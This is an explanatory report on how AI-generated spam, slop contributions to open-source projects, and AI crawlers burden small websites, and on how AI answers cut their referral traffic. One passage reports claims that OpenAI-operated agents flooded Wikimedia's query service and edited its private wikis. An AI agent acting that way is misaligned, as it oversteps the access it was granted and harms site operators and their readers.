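Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* provides the most direct measurement of how much AI-generated text reaches Google's results. In June 2025 the firm collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, kept the English articles and listicles, and ran them through Surfer, a commercial AI detector, which classed 14% as AI-generated. The share was 7% among articles in first place, and it was higher below tenth place than above it.

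In Graphite's own tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. The standard correction for these errors lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%. But Graphite measured the miss rate on articles it generated with GPT-4o, and text from newer models may be harder to detect.

Graphite contrasts AI's 14% share of the articles in search results with its share of new articles, which is roughly half. That comparison exaggerates how much the search engine keeps AI articles out, because the results include articles from before ChatGPT and the count of new articles doesn't. If half of the ranking articles were that old, AI would have written 28% of the newer ones. AI articles would still be under-represented, but by a factor of about two instead of three and a half.

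For search terms that had both kinds of article, Graphite picked one of each at random, and the human-written one tended to rank higher, a difference far too consistent to be chance. This doesn't show that Google demotes pages because AI wrote them, and Graphite warns that it can't isolate the effect of one variable on ranking. Human-written articles may more often sit on old, well-linked sites, so an AI article on an established newspaper's site might also rank well.

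Obscure searches are a bigger gap. The sample of 31,493 terms in ten commercial and general-interest categories may contain few topics like the discontinued dishwasher, where spammers gain most from cheap text because they have few competitors. Results also varied by subject within the sample. Surfer classified 4.5% of food articles and 14.1% of productivity articles as AI-generated with high confidence.

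AI-generated articles make up a slightly larger share of chatbot citations than of Google results. Graphite turned 100 search terms per category into questions and put them to ChatGPT and Perplexity. It classified 18% of each chatbot's cited articles as AI-generated. A reader who gets a wrong fact from a chatbot may never see the page it came from. Ray says Google's own AI answers repeat errors from mass-produced pages as fact.

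Spammers also target AI answers, and Google now counts attempts to manipulate its own as spam. One tactic is for a company to publish a "best of" list with its own product at the top. Ray tested 100 searches for business software and found that 83% of the Google AI answers that cited such a list recommended a competitor instead of the company that wrote it. The other 17% may be enough to keep the tactic going, because the lists cost so little to produce.

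Spam doesn't crowd out human writing where most people look, since the first result for an ordinary search is usually a page that a person wrote, at least on the 2025 figures. Graphite suspects that AI's share of new articles stopped growing because AI pages rank poorly. The share levelled off at about half rather than falling to zero, which makes sense if most of these pages fail but cost almost nothing to publish.

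### Honest sites and the spam filter

A filter that protects readers can still harm the people who write for them. Google doesn't publish how its filter weighs evidence, but any filter that estimates probabilities will treat unknown sites more harshly as spam increases. In Bayes' rule, the odds that a site is spam are

odds after looking at the site = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common a site's features are among spam sites, divided by how common they are among honest ones. For example, a new site about local churches might have few links to it and features that are half as common among spam sites as among honest ones, so its ratio is 0.5. If 10% of new sites are spam, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the filter gives the church site a 5% chance of being spam. If half of new sites are spam, the chance rises to 33%. A filter that demotes every site above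 25% would then demote the church site, even though its content hasn't changed.

An established site is much safer. If years of incoming links give it a ratio of 0.01, the filter puts its chance of being spam at only 1%, even when half of all sites are spam. The extra caution therefore harms sites without a reputation, which are often small and new.

Some of Google's stated practices could make such mistakes worse. It ranks mainly page by page but also uses some site-wide signals, and it generally presumes a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. An honest site can also look mass-produced. A local-history society that publishes a short page for each of 900 gravestones, all in the same layout, has a templated section much like those Taylor describes.

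The same presumption could hurt a forum whose owner can't keep up with spammers. Google's examples of link spam include forum posts that thank everybody for the "great info" and advertise a pizzeria in the signature. *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026) lists a new Google warning about user-generated spam among October's changes. If enough of these posts stay up, the forum's genuine threads may rank lower too.

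Much less is known about how often filters demote honest sites than about how often AI pages appear in search results. When Google launched its September update, Schwartz warned of possible "collateral damage" in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (2026). In an article on another update, he wrote that some sites will always get hit without spamming. He has covered Google's updates for many years and is probably right, but he gives no numbers, and Google's August notice contains no error rate.

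To count the honest small sites demoted by search updates aimed at spam, researchers would need a sample of small sites they had already judged honest, with their search rankings before and after each update. Complaints from owners are a poor substitute because spammers complain too, and a fall in visits may come from AI answers instead of a demotion.

### Submissions that take seconds to write and hours to check

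Spam also reaches small sites directly, through anything that lets a stranger submit text. A forum owner has to read a suspicious post before deleting it, and a machine can write the next one in seconds. *Communication and Hostile AIs*, a blog post by a free-software user, extends the point to book publishers and newspaper letters pages, which need work from unknown people but already received too much of it. The writer also reports seeing few signs of AI spam on Reddit so far, so the damage to discussion sites is uneven. Much of the evidence from forums is one person's impression of one site. Karpiniec, for example, found the spam on Bluesky "kind of nasty" and suspected that the network suffered because it had no users before language models.

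Open-source software projects have left better records because they do much of their work in public. Anybody can read and reuse their code, and most projects let strangers report bugs or propose changes, called pull requests. The maintainers, often volunteers, then review the changes. Writing a sensible change used to take enough effort to discourage people who didn't care about the project. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its February 2026 post *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explains that "the cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not". The title refers to 1993, when newcomers began arriving on the discussion network Usenet faster than its regulars could teach them the customs.

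Open Elements' *When "Contributions" Become a Burden* (2026) reports that maintainers of Godot, a tool for making video games, received dozens of poor AI-generated pull requests a day and called reviewing them "demoralizing". In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Vanderose studied pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop. The number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely accepted them and typically closed them within three days. Submitters disclosed using AI in 14% of cases.

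These counts show which submissions maintainers believed were AI-written. Most gave no reason for the label, and some wrote only that a submission looked like AI to them, so the total must include some clumsy work by human beginners. It also leaves out any AI-written change good enough to pass unnoticed.

### How curl's bad reports became good ones

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Starting in 2019, the project paid people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the team was getting about two security reports a week. About 20% of that year's reports were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to describe a real flaw, so the team had to investigate about 20 reports to find one. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a Chinese-language essay on how open-source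 projects are narrowing access for outsiders, says that more than 15% of reports were real in earlier years.

Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to invent flaws. By then, the scheme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 real flaws.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg later wrote that the slop had been "practically gone" since spring 2026. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts, puts the share of reports that identified real flaws back at 15 to 16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI help. Ending the payments may have driven away opportunists, but better models probably explain much of the improvement, since maintainers of Linux, Firefox and other projects noticed the same change.

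The improvement didn't shorten the curl team's working hours. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg says that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours. The team can't ignore these reports, because many of them are correct. A project can therefore run out of reviewers even if it receives no spam, and a better spam filter would not help it.

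Automatic checks help with some submissions. Pull requests never became a problem for curl, Chiang explains, because nobody on the team has to look at one until it has passed all 200 of the project's automatic tests. The company behind the drawing software tldraw, however, received AI-written changes that passed its tests but ignored how the rest of the program was designed.

### Projects that closed the door

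Several projects have stopped taking code from strangers. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) collects most of the cases below from the first half of the year. The last two come from *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem* (Smith, 2026) and *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Project or forum | What changed |
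|---|---|---|
| January 15 | tldraw | A program closes all outsiders' pull requests |
| January 27 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Only invited people may propose code |
| January 31 | curl | No more payments for security reports |
| March 14 | Jazzband, a group maintaining 84 Python projects | The group announced that it would shut down |
| June 5 | Ladybird, a web browser with over 1,200 past contributors | Only maintainers may change the code |
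| October | r/opensource, a Reddit forum | New restrictions on AI-generated projects |
| November | ESLint, a tool that checks code for errors | The end of its scheme for paying contributors |

AI spam wasn't the only motive. Jazzband had let all its members change its projects, which it no longer considered safe amid AI-generated spam. Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, said that a substantial change to the code no longer proves good faith, but he also worried about patient attackers who earn a project's trust and then abuse it. tldraw's founder, who uses AI to write code himself, asks in *stay away from my trash* why he should want outsiders' code at all now that writing code is the easy part.

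Outright bans on AI are uncommon among big open-source projects. On November 11, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that refused AI-generated contributions. According to Chiang, by November 20 it listed 24 of the 221 projects whose policies it tracked, and most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. The site covers only popular or widely used projects, so it doesn't show how a lone maintainer with 50 users handles AI-generated contributions.

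Ladybird still publishes its source on the open web under the same licence, so anyone can read, copy and build on it, and the project still welcomes bug reports. But would-be contributors without a track record lose out. In February, GitHub let maintainers limit pull requests to existing collaborators, and in June it let them cap how many an outsider can have open. Later in June it also let them close bug reports to outsiders. Chiang minds this more, because bug reports are the main way for people who don't program to tell a project that something is broken. Since October 28, GitHub has been able to exempt people from the cap automatically if their account is old enough or the project has accepted enough of their work.

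Such rules favor contributors with a track record, much as search engines favor sites with years of incoming links, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. GitHub concedes that its restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. The terminal program Ghostty instead requires an existing member to vouch for a newcomer, and keeps its list of trusted people in a public plain text file. A beginner who knows nobody in the project still has to find someone willing to vouch for them.

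## What crawlers do to a small server

Even a site that accepts no submissions from the public has to respond to requests for its pages, and many of those requests now come from crawlers that copy pages in bulk. The harm to a small site depends on both how many pages the crawlers fetch and which ones.

### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

Readers tend to visit the same pages. On a wiki with 10,000 articles, a few hundred may get most of a day's visits. The server can therefore save work with a cache, a store of finished pages. The server builds a page for the first reader, keeps a copy, and sends that copy to everyone else who requests the same address, until someone edits the page or the copy expires. Sending a copy takes about as little computation as sending a file from a static site.

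A bulk crawler follows every link it finds. It requests an article that nobody has opened for months, then the article's fifty old versions, its printable form and its list of incoming links. None of these pages are cached, so the server has to build each one from the database.

Suppose a server takes one second to build a page, and its cache holds 95% of the pages that readers request but only 10% of those that a crawler requests. If sending a stored copy takes no time, the server spends an average of 0.05 seconds on each request from a reader and 0.9 seconds, or 18 times as long, on each request from the crawler.

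A site's software can also generate far more addresses than there are pages that someone wrote. A shop's product list with six filters, each either off or set to one of five options, has 6⁶ = 46,656 versions. A code archive with 2,000 files and 500 saved versions of the project has a million addresses if visitors can open every file in every version. Letting them compare any two versions of a file adds 124,750 addresses per file. People use very few of these pages, but a crawler can reach all of them by following links.

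### When the queue stops emptying

A dynamic site typically runs a fixed number of worker processes, each of which builds one page at a time. The load on them is

load = requests per second × seconds per page / number of workers

A server with four workers that each need one second per page can finish four pages a second. If crawlers send five requests a second, the load is 1.25 times the server's capacity, and the queue grows by one request every second. After a minute, 60 requests are waiting, and a reader who clicks a link waits 15 seconds. After an hour the wait would be 15 minutes, but by then the reader's browser has given up or the server has started to refuse requests. Readers also reload the page, which adds to the queue, and a worker may still build the page they abandoned.

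Requests arrive in bunches, so delays begin before the load reaches 1. The waits below come from the standard formula for a queue with four workers, random arrivals, and page-building times that vary around an average of one second.

| Requests per second | Load | Average wait before a worker starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 seconds |
| 3.6 | 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 3.8 | 0.95 | 4.5 seconds |
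| 5 | 1.25 | Grows without limit |

A single crawler can easily send five requests a second. Ten crawlers that each send one request every two seconds produce the same load together, though each operator could reasonably think its own crawler was restrained. Even one company may not know how many requests it sends in total. Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams at a big company may take the same data separately.

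At five requests a second, a crawler would fetch the code archive's million addresses in 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. The four workers can't keep up with that rate, so a complete copy would take at least 2.9 days, and readers would have to compete with the crawler for the workers throughout. If ten companies each copied the archive once a month, one after another, they would keep the workers fully busy for 29 days.

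### The bandwidth bill

Some hosts also charge for bandwidth, the amount of data a site sends. Prices vary widely. If a host charges 9 cents a gigabyte and the archive's pages average 100 kilobytes, a full copy is 100 gigabytes and costs the owner $9. At that price, a museum with a million photographs of 5 megabytes each would send 5,000 gigabytes per copy, which would cost $450, or $4,500 if ten companies each took one.

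For text pages, computation is usually a bigger problem than bandwidth. Five pages a second is only half a megabyte a second, which an ordinary connection carries easily, but the worker processes that build those pages fall behind. Bandwidth is usually the bigger problem for images and video, because the files are large and the server only has to send stored copies.

Many small sites have a flat-rate plan and never get a bandwidth bill. But they often share a server with the host's other customers, so the host has a reason to restrict a site that attracts too many requests.

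### What Wikimedia has measured

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, is far larger than a hobbyist's wiki, but it serves the same kind of pages and has published unusually detailed figures. According to Petrillo and Müller, it handles about 25 billion page views a month with two primary data centres and five caching centres. A nearby caching centre usually serves recently read articles. Other requests go to a primary data centre, which uses more resources.

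Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. The two figures don't cover exactly the same requests, because the 65% also includes bots that use other routes into Wikimedia's systems. If they did, a bot's page view would generate about three and a half times as much resource-intensive traffic as a person's.

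The engineers noticed the imbalance while moving some systems. Only a fraction of the requests that put a heavy load on the servers came from programs that ran a page's JavaScript code, as browsers normally do. This test can miss bots that operate a real browser, so the true share of bot requests may be higher. Human readers can also cause a heavy load. When Pope Leo XIV was announced in May 2025, editors kept updating the article that many people were reading, and each edit made the stored copies out of date.

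The bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images, video and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025. Mueller and colleagues attribute this growth largely to programs collecting images for AI models. The growth left less capacity for sudden surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had over 2.8 million views in a day, which was manageable. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. A few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

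The problem has lasted, but the newer evidence doesn't show whether it has grown. A planning page on MediaWiki, the website for Wikipedia's software, still gave the 35% and 65% figures in March 2026. That month, Tweed (2026) said in *New global API rate limits* that automated requests were still putting an "unsustainable load" on the servers. He announced limits on requests through Wikimedia's APIs, its interfaces for programs, where about 33% of requests came from unidentified senders. In its 2026–27 plan, the foundation aims to halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

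The Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone run detailed queries on Wikimedia's free database of facts, failed more seriously. During an outage in May 2026, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). In October the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to this service.

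The foundation said only that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) also reports. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* goes further, calling the activity an AI-powered attack that probably disrupted the servers. There is reason for caution, because scraping can't have been the whole cause of a problem with the same service on May 7. Engineers first blamed a group of scrapers and limited their requests, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). Fewer queries then timed out, but the data kept falling further behind.

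### Museums, code projects and a personal site

By late 2024, some museums and libraries were reporting that bots had strained or broken the servers behind their online collections. To find out how common this was, Weinberg surveyed 43 institutions for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), a report for the GLAM-E Lab research group, which works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Thirty-nine reported a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots collecting AI training data.

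Those are 91% and 63% of the respondents, but the shares among all such institutions are probably lower, since those with overloaded servers had more reason to answer. The 27 also had to infer a bot's purpose from its behaviour. COAR, an association of research repositories, has also reported similar trouble at open repositories, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing.

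Code-hosting sites are vulnerable because they have so many URLs. In Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025), the founder of SourceHut, a platform for open-source projects, is among the operators who complain of aggressive crawlers. Scrapers also target Wikimedia's code-review site and bug tracker. According to Ott's *Webspace Invaders* (2026), JS Bin, a tool for trying out web code, had traffic spikes so large that its owner struggled to keep it online.

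The most detailed account comes from Matthias Ott, a web designer whose site was on an ordinary shared-hosting plan. He learned of the problem only when a friend in Canada couldn't open the site. It also failed to load from Brazil, Czechia, India, Japan and the Netherlands, among other places. His hosting company had seen a flood of requests, assumed it was an attack, and blocked whole countries without telling him.

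Ott found millions of requests over a couple of days in his server's logs. Two million in two days would average about 12 a second, nearly three times what the four workers in the earlier example could handle. Some requests carried the names of crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and many others came from unidentified addresses in Singapore, Shenzhen and elsewhere in Asia. He doesn't say how many came from each, so we can't tell whether the named companies alone would have caused trouble.

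The crawlers apparently never took Ott's site down. His host's filter caused most of the harm by blocking readers who had nothing to do with the crawling. Ott then spent several weeks moving to a virtual private server, a rented share of a computer that he controls, so that nobody else could add such a filter.

### How much of the traffic comes from bots

Broader counts come mostly from companies that offer tools to control bots, and those companies benefit when site owners worry about bots. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* covers over 5,000 sites that use the company's tracking tools. In November 2026 it attributed 34% of page views to bots it could identify and classed 29% of that bot traffic as AI-related, so identified AI bots made about 10% of all page views on those sites.

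In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic, in a post quoted by FlowingData (2026). Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figure as 57.5% of requests for web pages. Newswav's *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* summarises a count that found a much lower share, across more than 130,000 applications and interfaces protected by a security company.

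| Source | Sample | Period | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Agents | Page views on 5,000+ sites, identified bots only | November 2026 | 34% |
| Digital Applied, from Cloudflare data | Requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Newswav | Traffic to 130,000+ protected applications and interfaces | July to September 2025 | 29% |

Much of the difference may come from the definitions. Known Agents counts only bots it can name, while an estimate of all automated traffic also has to include bots that disguise themselves. The customers differ too, and a bank's login page attracts different bots than a gardening blog does.

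The trend is also uncertain. FlowingData reports that bots had made up 30% of traffic nine months earlier. But Known Agents, then called Dark Visitors, put their share at about 40% for 2025 in its *2025 Year In Review*, which is higher than its present figure. Bots had also sent more requests than people on single days well before Prince's announcement. On April 26, 2025, people sent 34.5% of requests, according to Cloudflare data that Ott quotes.

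Traffic can grow by a large percentage and still be small. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) describes a 300% surge in bot traffic that brings site owners no new revenue. Akamai (2026), which sells bot protection, reports that AI bot traffic on its network has grown more than 300% since it began tracking it. But Akamai also found that AI bots made up only about 1 to 1.5% of all bot traffic on American shopping sites.

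Bots can also account for a larger share of a server's work than of its page views. If Known Agents' mix of visitors came to the wiki in the first example, and every bot behaved like the bulk crawler there, AI bots would cause about 26% of the work, other bots 64%, and readers the remaining 10%. Real bots vary, and some request only popular pages, but the example shows why a server can be busy even when it has few readers.

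### Training, retrieval and scrapers without a name

AI companies use training crawlers to copy pages in bulk for building models. For retrieval, they use other bulk crawlers to build a search index, and fetchers to open particular pages when a user asks a question.

Each kind's share of bot visits can be estimated from the Known Agents figures. Anthropic's ClaudeBot, a training crawler, makes 3.1% of all bot visits and 22.6% of training visits, so training must account for about 14% of all bot visits (3.1 / 22.6). The same calculation for PetalBot, Huawei's search crawler, gives about 13% for AI search indexing. The AI-related total is 29%, which leaves about 2% for fetchers, AI agents and anything else.

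On these sites, AI companies' bulk crawling is therefore split almost equally between training and search, so a site that blocked only the training crawlers would still receive about half of the AI traffic. Much of the other bot traffic is unrelated to AI. Four companies that sell data to search marketers (Ahrefs, Semrush, Moz and Majestic) together make about 15% of bot visits, slightly more than all the training crawlers. A testing bot that appears to be Known Agents' own makes another 7.7%, more than Googlebot.

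Fetchers make up a larger share of traffic in other samples. In the data that Newswav summarises, they made 29% of the combined crawler and fetcher traffic in Asia-Pacific, the region with the highest share of crawlers. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports growth of nearly 8,000% in AI agents. In the Known Agents data, an agent's average session is 15 requests over two minutes, or one every eight seconds. Thirty-two agents at that pace would send four requests a second, enough to occupy all four workers in the queue example if none of the pages were cached.

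None of these breakdowns covers scrapers that hide their identity. Many now send requests through residential proxies, which are phones, computers and other devices on home internet connections. A scraper can spread its requests over thousands of homes, so each address appears to belong to one ordinary reader. The devices' owners may not know this is happening. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikimedia Hackathon 2026* lists a talk by a Wikimedia engineer whose description includes the question "Why is your smart plug making 30 GB of internet traffic?"

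Disguised bots also distort the statistics. heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* reports that Wikimedia had counted some bots as human readers until it improved its methods. Anyone can also send a request under the name of a well-known crawler. Known Agents has observed a widespread campaign in which an attacker poses as AI bots while scanning sites for security holes, so an owner who finds "GPTBot" in the logs can't be sure OpenAI sent the request without checking where it came from.

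The evidence against AI companies is strongest for crawlers with confirmed identities, which make roughly a tenth of page views in the Known Agents sample. The evidence is indirect for hidden scrapers. They became more common during the AI boom, and they copy whole sites, as a company collecting training data would. Wikimedia's engineers, who see more of this traffic than most people do, trace the majority of it to AI. But price-comparison services and data resellers also copy sites in bulk, and nobody has measured what share of the hidden traffic goes to AI companies.

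### What better hosting can fix

Five requests a second is very little traffic, and many small sites that fail under it are badly built. If a server needs only a thousandth of a second to send a stored file, the load in the queue example falls from 1.25 to about 0.001. The crawler would hardly affect the walking club's static site. Ott's articles seldom change, so stored copies could have spared his server most of its work too, although his host might still have reacted to the number of requests.

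Owners can also pass the work to a content delivery network, a company whose servers stand between a site and its visitors and keep copies of its pages. This works only for pages that the network can store in advance or that someone will request again.

| Site or page | Do stored copies solve the problem? |
|---|---|
| Static site with mostly text | Yes |
| Blog that looks the same to every visitor | Yes, once the owner sets up a cache |
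| Public forum threads | Partly, since each new post makes the copy out of date |
| Large photo collection | They save computation, but somebody still pays for bandwidth |
| Old versions of wiki pages | Yes, if the software can store them permanently |
| Catalogue searches, shop filters and code comparisons | No, there are too many possible pages |

The million old file versions in the code archive never change, so the owner could build each page once and store them all in 100 gigabytes. But the archive has about 250 million possible comparisons between versions, and the four workers would need almost two years to build those pages in advance.

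Wikimedia has capable engineers and its own network of caches, but scrapers still disrupt the engineers' work. Wikimedia may have caused some of this trouble itself. HaeB, a Wikipedia volunteer, pointed out in a comment on the post by Mueller and colleagues that the foundation had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so even a considerate company had to request them one by one. Wikimedia also plans to replace the Wikidata Query Service's software with something more robust, which suggests that the old software was part of the problem there.

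Mueller replied that bulk downloads might help researchers but wouldn't necessarily stop AI companies from scraping, because scrapers also fetch text that Wikimedia already offers for download. She argued that companies that copy the whole web are likely to prefer one tool that works on every site to a special method for each. If she is right, a small archive that offers bulk downloads may still get the same crawlers as before.

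Blocking crawlers takes time even for someone who knows how to do it. Ott has a job and a family, and found the thought of spending weekends on lists of blocked addresses exhausting. The easiest remedy for a volunteer is often to remove public access to the pages that take the most computation to produce. A wiki's owner can show old versions only to people with an account, which protects the server but prevents other readers from checking how an article has changed.

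## What sites get back for being crawled

Search engines crawl sites and send them readers in return, but AI companies can fetch the same pages and answer a question without sending anyone. How much a site loses depends on how many readers stop at the answer and how much the owner needed them.

### How an answer replaces a visit

A walker who wanted to know whether a ridge path was safe in winter used to get a list of links from Google and open a walking club's route description. In May 2024, Google began showing American users AI Overviews above the links for some searches, and it later extended the feature to more than 100 countries. Each overview is a summary that a language model writes from several web pages, with links to a few of them. The walker may now get the answer from the club's page without opening it.

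The walker may also ask ChatGPT instead of searching Google. ChatGPT may look up the club's page and summarise it, or it may answer from its training without a link. Either way, the club loses the visit that Google might have sent.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses browsing records from American households' desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because many people use ChatGPT for tasks they would never have visited a website for, such as drafting a letter or fixing code. But over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside website, compared with 9.6% for Google.

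Households that took up ChatGPT searched slightly more at first, but after 20 to 30 weeks their use of Google, Bing and Yahoo had dropped by about 39% relative to households that adopted it later. People choose when to start using a chatbot, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied what happened after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts on February 5, 2025, a date that OpenAI chose rather than its users. They compared existing ChatGPT users who gained the feature with users of Gemini, Google's chatbot. Conventional searching showed no detectable change overall, but households that had searched little before cut their searches by 35.8%. ChatGPT's web search seems to replace Google for some people, and the 39% drop probably has other causes too.

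### Clicks with and without a summary

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examines what people did immediately after a Google search. A panel of 900 American adults let the researchers record their browsing in March 2025, and about 18% of the panel's searches produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
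|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, and some questions need only a one-line answer, whoever provides it. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the person searching and the query's length and form, but they warn that their data can't establish cause. They also collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, so they may have misjudged who saw a summary. Random mistakes of this kind would usually make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

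Deciding at random who sees AI summaries avoids the problem of different queries. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a two-week experiment of this kind, which Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 people. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Participants who saw summaries were no more satisfied with their searches than those who did not. The participants were volunteers and relatively active, knowledgeable users, so the effect on other people may differ.

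### Wikipedia, news publishers and small sites

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect of Google's AI Overviews on a single large website, Wikipedia. They compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, before and after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States. Google didn't introduce them in Germany until 2025, after the study period.

| Search visits to the average article, per month | English | German |
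|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4,222 | 624 |
| May to December 2024 | 3,559 | 557 |
| Share of visits kept | 84.3% | 89.2% |

Dividing 0.843 by 0.892 gives 0.945, so English articles lost about 5.5% of their search visits relative to German ones. A similar comparison with French gives 4.8%. The researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month. Without the German comparison, Wikipedia might have blamed AI Overviews for the whole 15.7% fall, which is nearly three times the estimated effect.

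The effect on readers who had Google's summaries was probably larger than 5.5%. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss occurred there, American search visits fell by about 14% (5.45 / 0.40), and Google showed a summary for only some of those searches. The American drop would be smaller if some of the loss came from other countries that gained the feature during 2024.

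The available figures for news publishers are simple before-and-after comparisons. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, in which the median member's Google referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported losses as gains. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Google referrals to news sites fell by about 9% between January and March 2025, although news traffic also depends on the season and on events. Another Cloudflare post, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, July 2026), reports that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in under a year in some heavily crawled categories. That figure is the worst case and doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes, and Cloudflare sells publishers tools to control crawlers.

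None of these figures measures what a hobbyist's site has lost. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Padilla and colleagues, who found that people visited smaller websites less after they began using a chatbot. Shi and colleagues sorted sites by content and business model instead of size. Reference, academic and software-development sites received a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while sites funded by advertising received a smaller share. ChatGPT's referrals were also less concentrated on a few popular sites. A specialist site may therefore receive a relatively large share of the few visits that ChatGPT sends.

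### Are the remaining clicks worth more?

Google replies that AI Overviews make searching easier, lead people to search more, and send them to helpful pages through links. AI and search companies also argue that clicks are stable overall, or that the remaining clicks are better quality.

Total clicks could be stable even if people click less after each search, as long as they also search more. Suppose AI Overviews appear on 18% of searches and lower the click rate on those from 15% to 8%, as in the panel study. The average click rate would fall from 15% to 13.7%, and people would have to search 9% more to make up for it. Any extra searches didn't make up for the loss at Wikipedia. Its search visits fell relative to the German edition's, even counting visits from people who searched more often or clicked a citation in a summary.

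A stable total could also result from gains for some sites offsetting losses for others. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe, found that Reddit communities received more comments from more people after AI Overviews appeared. Reddit often ranks below the top results in ordinary search, but Google's summaries cite it heavily, so the summaries may have made it easier to find. Wikipedia already ranked near the top and had less to gain.

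The claim about quality is harder to test, because average quality rises automatically when the least interested readers stay away. Suppose a site gets 80 quick visits worth half a cent each and 20 long ones worth 5 cents each, for a total of $1.40. If AI answers replace half of the quick visits, the average value of a visit rises from 1.4 to 2 cents, but the owner is worse off because the total falls to $1.20.

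### Pages fetched for each visitor sent

Cloudflare publishes a measure of the exchange between sites and the companies that crawl them:

crawl-to-referral ratio = pages a company's crawlers fetch / visits that arrive from its services

In *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, Belson and Rhea explain how Cloudflare counts a company's crawling and the visits that company sends to sites. For crawling, Cloudflare counts requests for web pages, but not images, from all the crawlers and fetchers that identify themselves as the company's. It recognises visits by the Referer header, in which a browser can identify the site a reader came from.

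PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio* gives the 2025 figures in the table below, and SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) gives the 2026 figures. Both use Cloudflare's data.

| Company | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,065 | 47,778 | 484 |
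| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

In October 2026 Microsoft's ratio was 39. Cloudflare had counted no referrals at all from the French AI company Mistral since August.

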